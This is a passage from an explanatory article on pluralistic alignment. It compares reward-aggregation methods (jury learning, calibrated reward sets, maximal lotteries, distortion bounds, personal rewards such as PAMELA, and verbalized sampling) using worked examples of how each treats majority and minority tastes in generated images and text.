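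If the developer has only choices, the result depends on how the fitted scores are spaced. Suppose the scores for the simple, medium and complex images are 1, 0 and −1 for the twenty and the reverse for the ten. Any mix with equal shares of simple and complex images then gives both groups an average score of 0, so the rule does not favor the medium image over such a mix. A generator that started out making each image a third of the time would keep doing so at any KL weight.

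*MPO* (2025) also reports that balancing competing goals makes training unstable, and that the developer has to pay for several reward models as well as the usual reinforcement learning.

### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) lets the designer decide whose votes count by allocating jury seats to kinds of annotator, such as four novelists and eight general readers. A model trained on individual annotators' past labels predicts how each annotator would judge a new item. The system then draws many juries that fit the allocation, averages the predicted votes within each jury, and reports the median of those averages. Gordon and colleagues designed this method for classifiers, but a developer could use the median as a reward.

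The effect of seat allocation depends on whether jurors rate images or vote on pairs. Suppose a jury of twelve judges the three images, and nine of the jurors like complexity. If all twelve give ratings, the complex and medium images tie at 6, so a group with one taste needs at least ten seats for its favorite to win. If they vote on pairs, seven seats are enough.

A jury can help people whom the majority would otherwise outvote, and the developer has to choose the weights openly instead of letting them depend on who signed up. The developer still needs a reason for the allocation, whether accuracy, use or fairness. Reallocating seats can't remove a bias that every available annotator has, and the model will predict a juror's vote poorly if that juror has judged few similar items.

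### Rewards in proportion to the votes

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a set of rewards in which, for every pair of outputs, the share of rewards that score one higher should roughly match the share of people who prefer it. If 70 percent of annotators prefer poem A to poem B, about 70 percent of the rewards should score A higher.

The set can be small for the same reason an opinion poll can. If a developer could draw 25 annotators at random and copy each one's true reward, the share of the 25 favoring A would typically be within about 10 percentage points of the share in the whole population, however large. The paper proves that a set of about 1/ε rewards can reduce the average error to ε. But developers never observe anyone's true reward, and the paper argues that finding a perfectly calibrated set from votes is computationally hard.

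For the three images, a perfectly calibrated set could consist of two rewards, one for each taste, with weights of two-thirds and one-third. If the generator picked a reward at random according to these weights each time and made the image it scores highest, it would produce the simple image two-thirds of the time and the complex one a third of the time. But the votes also fit the other group of thirty described earlier, in which ten people like the medium image best and nobody likes the complex one best. A set based on that group would be just as well calibrated, but a generator using it this way would never produce the complex image.

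Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a starker example of how overall averages can mislead. One group chooses option A 80 percent of the time, and another group of the same size chooses it 20 percent of the time. A model that swaps the two rates is off by 60 percentage points for each group, yet it matches the overall rate of 50 percent exactly.

### Maximal lotteries

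Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the Borda count with a rule called a maximal lottery, which picks a mix of outputs that no other mix would beat in a majority vote, on average. The lottery is the best mixed strategy in a game where two players each name an output and the player whose output more voters prefer wins the margin of the vote. The researchers prove that Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a generator so that no rival generator would beat it on average, approximates this rule.

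In the earlier case of three people whose preferences run in a circle, the lottery gives each color a third of the output. In the case of five people and three colors, it picks blue, which the majority prefers. Adding near-copies of an answer doesn't change how much output the other answers get.

None of this helps a consistent minority, because the lottery always selects an output that beats every rival head to head, even if it wins by 51 votes to 49. The simple image would therefore appear every time. The lottery can also select a compromise, as it would in the earlier variation where the medium image beat both rivals although only three people liked it best.

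The table compares the methods on the original thirty people, with no KL penalty. It assumes the developer has found the two groups correctly.

| Method | What the generator makes | Average rating from the 20 | Average rating from the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | Always the simple image | 7 | 3 |
| Maximin, using ratings | Always the medium image | 6 | 6 |
| Calibrated set, one reward at a time | Simple two-thirds of the time, complex one-third | 5.67 | 4.33 |
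| A correct reward for each person | Each person's favorite | 7 | 7 |

Both groups would be happier always getting the medium image than getting the proportional mix, even though the mix looks fair. The mix does better when people can ask for several images and keep the best. Someone who likes complexity and asks for four images has an 80 percent chance of getting at least one complex image.

### How much average liking can a rule lose?

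*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines a training method's distortion as the highest average liking that any generator could achieve divided by the average liking the method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that people could end up with half the average liking that was possible.

In their model, each person's liking u for an output lies between 0 and 1, and the person chooses A over B with probability

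$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(u(A) - u(B))}}$$

This β describes how reliably people choose what they like more. It is not the KL weight, which other papers also call β. At β = 5, someone who likes A as much as possible and B not at all chooses A 99 percent of the time. In the bounds below, o(1) stands for a quantity that approaches zero as β grows.

| Method | Distortion with no KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
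|---|---|---|
| Any method that sees one comparison per person | at least (½ + o(1))β | at least (½ + o(1))β |
| Nash learning | (½ + o(1))β | (½ + o(1))β |
| Standard RLHF | between (1 − o(1))β and O(β²) | at least e^Ω(β) |

Nash learning thus does as well in the worst case as any method can on this kind of data. The worst case for standard RLHF is at least about twice as bad when no constraint keeps the generator close to its starting model. With such a constraint, it can grow exponentially with β, and it has no bound in terms of β if the developer picks the two outputs in each pair in a correlated way.

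The bounds get worse as β rises because perfectly reliable choices don't show how strongly people feel. Someone who wavers between two poems probably likes them about equally, but someone who always picks the same one may like it slightly more or much more. At β = 5, the exact lower bound is about 2.5, so even the best method could leave people with 40 percent of the achievable average.

These are worst cases, and they concern only averages. In the three-image example, the lottery lowers the average rating only slightly. With ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the simple image averages 0.78 and the medium one 0.83, a ratio of 1.07. But the lottery gives ten people an image they rate 3 out of 7. Nash learning's optimal bound is a good reason to use it to please people on average, but it doesn't show that the method protects minorities.

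### Personal rewards

A separate reward for each person could in principle prevent both outvoting and compromise. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset for this and a predictor trained on it, both called PAMELA. The dataset has 69,904 ratings of 5,077 pictures, which two recent image generators made in styles ranging from classical painting to food photography. Fifteen people rated each picture on a slider from "bad" to "excellent", and each person rated 365 pictures on average. The instructions asked at once how beautiful a picture was, how much people liked it and how drawn to it they were, which are questions that empirical aesthetics tries to separate.

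For each person in the training data, the predictor learns an embedding, a list of numbers adjusted to help predict that person's ratings. It combines the embedding with the picture, the prompt, descriptions of the picture, and facts such as the person's age and gender. A new user has no embedding, so they first rate 15 pictures. The system then finds the five people in the training data with the most similar preferences and blends their embeddings. This is the strategy of following people with similar taste, which worked for jokes once enough ratings were available.

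PAMELA was tested on 27 people whose ratings it had not trained on, and it correctly predicted which of two pictures a person rated higher in 66.3 percent of cases. HPSv3, the pooled reward model that scored *The Scream* so poorly, was correct in 64.3 percent.

Even that two-point gain may be overstated, because Maerten and colleagues tried several settings for new users on the same test set and reported the best result. That result used 15 pictures per user. With 5, 10, 20 or 25 pictures, accuracy ranged from 63.7 to 65.1 percent, sometimes below HPSv3's accuracy and sometimes above it. More pictures should not make a person's taste harder to identify, so the higher accuracy at 15 is probably due in part to chance.

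Personalization may not have caused the gain either. Removing personal identity from the model raised its accuracy for new users from 70.6 to 71.9 percent, averaged over PAMELA and two older datasets. For people already in the training data, it lowered accuracy from 73.1 to 71.2 percent. The embeddings therefore captured something real about the people in the training data, but using them for new users slightly reduced accuracy. PAMELA may have beaten HPSv3 partly because its training pictures were the same kind as the test pictures and were rated in the same way.

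A personal reward also had limited room to improve on a pooled one, because it can gain only where a person disagrees with the majority, and people side with the majority on most pairs. On pairs that divided users, where a pooled score can do no better than chance, PAMELA was right 55.2 percent of the time for new users and 61.4 percent for known ones. Many of the other errors involved pictures that a person had rated almost the same. When the researchers left out close pairs, PAMELA's accuracy rose to nearly 80 percent, but HPSv3 improved almost as much.

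Longer histories seem to help more. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, studied 631 users of Pick-a-Pic, a website where people generate pictures and choose between them. Their method scores every picture on 50 shared visual dimensions and learns only how much each user cares about each dimension. It predicted about 77 percent of held-out choices with personal weights, compared with about 69 percent with shared weights. Every user had supplied at least 11 other choices, and most had supplied more than 60. Part of the gain might come from people making similar choices within one session, which would be easier to predict than their choices a month later.

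### Do people prefer pictures made for them?

Maerten and colleagues also tested whether a personal reward leads to pictures that people like more. A language model repeatedly rewrote a prompt, and they selected the version whose picture had the highest reward. They did this for 18 prompts and six people whose ratings the reward model had learned from, then ran 7,650 blind comparisons and converted the results into Elo ratings.

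| How the researchers chose the prompt | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| PAMELA, for the viewer's own taste | 1065 |
| PAMELA, for another person's taste | 1038 |
| No rewriting | 1016 |
| HPSv3 | 959 |
| Q-Align, another pooled model | 922 |

A 27-point lead means that people would choose the picture made for them over one made for somebody else about 54 percent of the time. They would choose it over the picture from the original prompt, which it leads by 49 points, 57 percent of the time. Pictures made for somebody else also showed nearly half of that 49-point improvement, so that part did not depend on the viewer's particular taste.

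The poor results for HPSv3 and Q-Align are weaker evidence against pooling than they seem. Pictures made with a PAMELA reward for another person's taste still beat the originals, even though that reward is also a poor match for the viewer. HPSv3 probably failed because rewriting the prompt to raise its score exploited its errors. Maerten and colleagues describe the resulting pictures as oversaturated. A pooled reward trained on the PAMELA ratings would have been a fairer comparison, and it might do nearly as well as the personal one.

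Bai and colleagues report that pictures made with personalized rewards won 63 percent of comparisons with ordinary pictures. But an AI model judged those comparisons using a profile of each user's past choices, so the result shows that the pictures fitted the profiles without establishing that the users liked them.

A personal reward also does nothing about a bias that everyone shares, because each user's reward will faithfully learn it.

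### Expert scores and a deliberately narrow taste

Developers can collect expert judgments as ratings or as pairwise comparisons. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, experts rated 150 Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 and also made 45,900 pairwise comparisons. Their rankings agreed more closely when based on comparisons (0.795, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on ratings (0.697). One expert's 4 may be another's 3, and comparisons avoid this problem. The researchers then used comparisons to order the paintings and ratings on which experts agreed to set the scale. Two ways of doing this gave almost identical scores.

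This makes the average more precise, but each painting still gets one score, so a school of painting that two of the five experts love can still lose. The paper's AI model learned from its own comparisons of other paintings, and the researchers used the expert scores only to test it. Its correlation with those scores rose from 0.504 to 0.709. An AI model can evidently come closer to experts' rankings without training on their votes, at least for paintings judged by explicit traditional criteria.

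The image company Krea took a different approach when it developed a model with Black Forest Labs (The Decoder, *BFL and Krea release FLUX.1 Krea*, 2025). Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* calls the model "opinionated" and says it overcomes the oversaturated "AI look". According to a summary of Krea's reasoning in *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), mixing different people's tastes leads to bland compromises, with simple symmetrical compositions and softened textures. Krea therefore trained towards one clear artistic direction, and found that fewer than a million very good examples were enough.

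Here a developer ran into the compromise problem, though the summary doesn't report a controlled comparison between mixed and narrow data. Narrowing the data avoids the compromise by favoring one group's taste. If a developer trained only on the ten people who like complexity, those ten would get an image they rate 7, and the other twenty would get one they rate 3. That is reasonable for one product among many, since people who dislike the style can use another, but it would be much harder to defend in a model that most people had to use.

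Krea has since changed direction. When it introduced its next model, Krea (2026) complained that other models tend to give users something "polished, safe, and nice". In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues say they want to offer a wide range of styles and let users steer with reference pictures. They argue that automatic aesthetic scores are biased, for example by treating deliberate blur as a fault, so they use these scores only to drop extremely poor images. They still fine-tune on a small, hand-picked set. Krea has also retired the opinionated model from its platform, but companies replace old models for many reasons, so this doesn't show that the narrow approach failed.

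### Asking for variety

Users can recover some variety without changing the reward. Zhang and colleagues, who measured annotators' liking for typical text, propose a method called verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of one joke. They argue that a preference-trained model gives the most typical joke when asked for one, but gives something closer to the range it learned before preference training when asked for a distribution.

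By an automatic measure, this produced creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one piece at a time did. People also rated how much the two outputs in a pair differed, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One at a time | Several in a list | Several with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

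Asking for a list produced nearly all the gain for jokes, while the probabilities produced most of it for poems and stories. In a test on poems with one family of models, the method kept about 67 percent of the starting model's variety after preference training, compared with 24 percent for ordinary requests.

Variety helps only if it includes something the user likes. Five poems can have different subjects and still all rhyme, which is no use to a reader who wants unrhymed verse. The method also leaves the choice to the user, which suits people who know their own taste. If software chooses instead, using the old pooled reward, it will probably pick the typical poem again.

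### What these methods cost

Personal rewards need data from every person, and the PAMELA results suggest that 15 ratings help very little. A user who makes hundreds of pictures a month will supply enough choices just by using the product, but someone who wants one poem for a wedding won't, so they will get whatever the pooled reward scores highest.

Bai and colleagues warn that a person's history, and even the learned weights, may reveal private information. PAMELA's predictor also used demographic facts such as age, gender and nationality, but removing them lowered accuracy for new users by only about 0.3 percentage points and slightly raised it for known users. A developer could therefore leave them out with almost no loss of accuracy.

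A personal reward can also narrow what one person sees. Suppose a reader picks rhymed poems over unrhymed ones 60 percent of the time. A reward fitted to those choices would score rhymed poems about 0.4 higher, and training with a KL weight of 0.1 would raise their share of the output from 50 to 98 percent. The reader's weaker taste for unrhymed verse would be mostly ignored, as a minority's taste is in a pooled reward. The reader would also have few chances to get used to difficult poems. Bai and colleagues mention a related risk, that personalization may reinforce biased preferences. Showing some outputs that the reward doesn't favor would reduce both problems, but the reader would see more outputs they dislike.

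Group methods need less data from each person, but they can't protect a group they don't detect. If one person in a hundred has a certain taste, a pool of 200 annotators will include two such people on average, and 13 percent of the time it will include none. Using smaller groups doesn't solve this because, as Wu and Bodhwani point out, there are then fewer people from whom to estimate each group's preferences. A person with a very rare taste may do better to describe it in the request, provided the generator will still make something that most annotators would have voted against.
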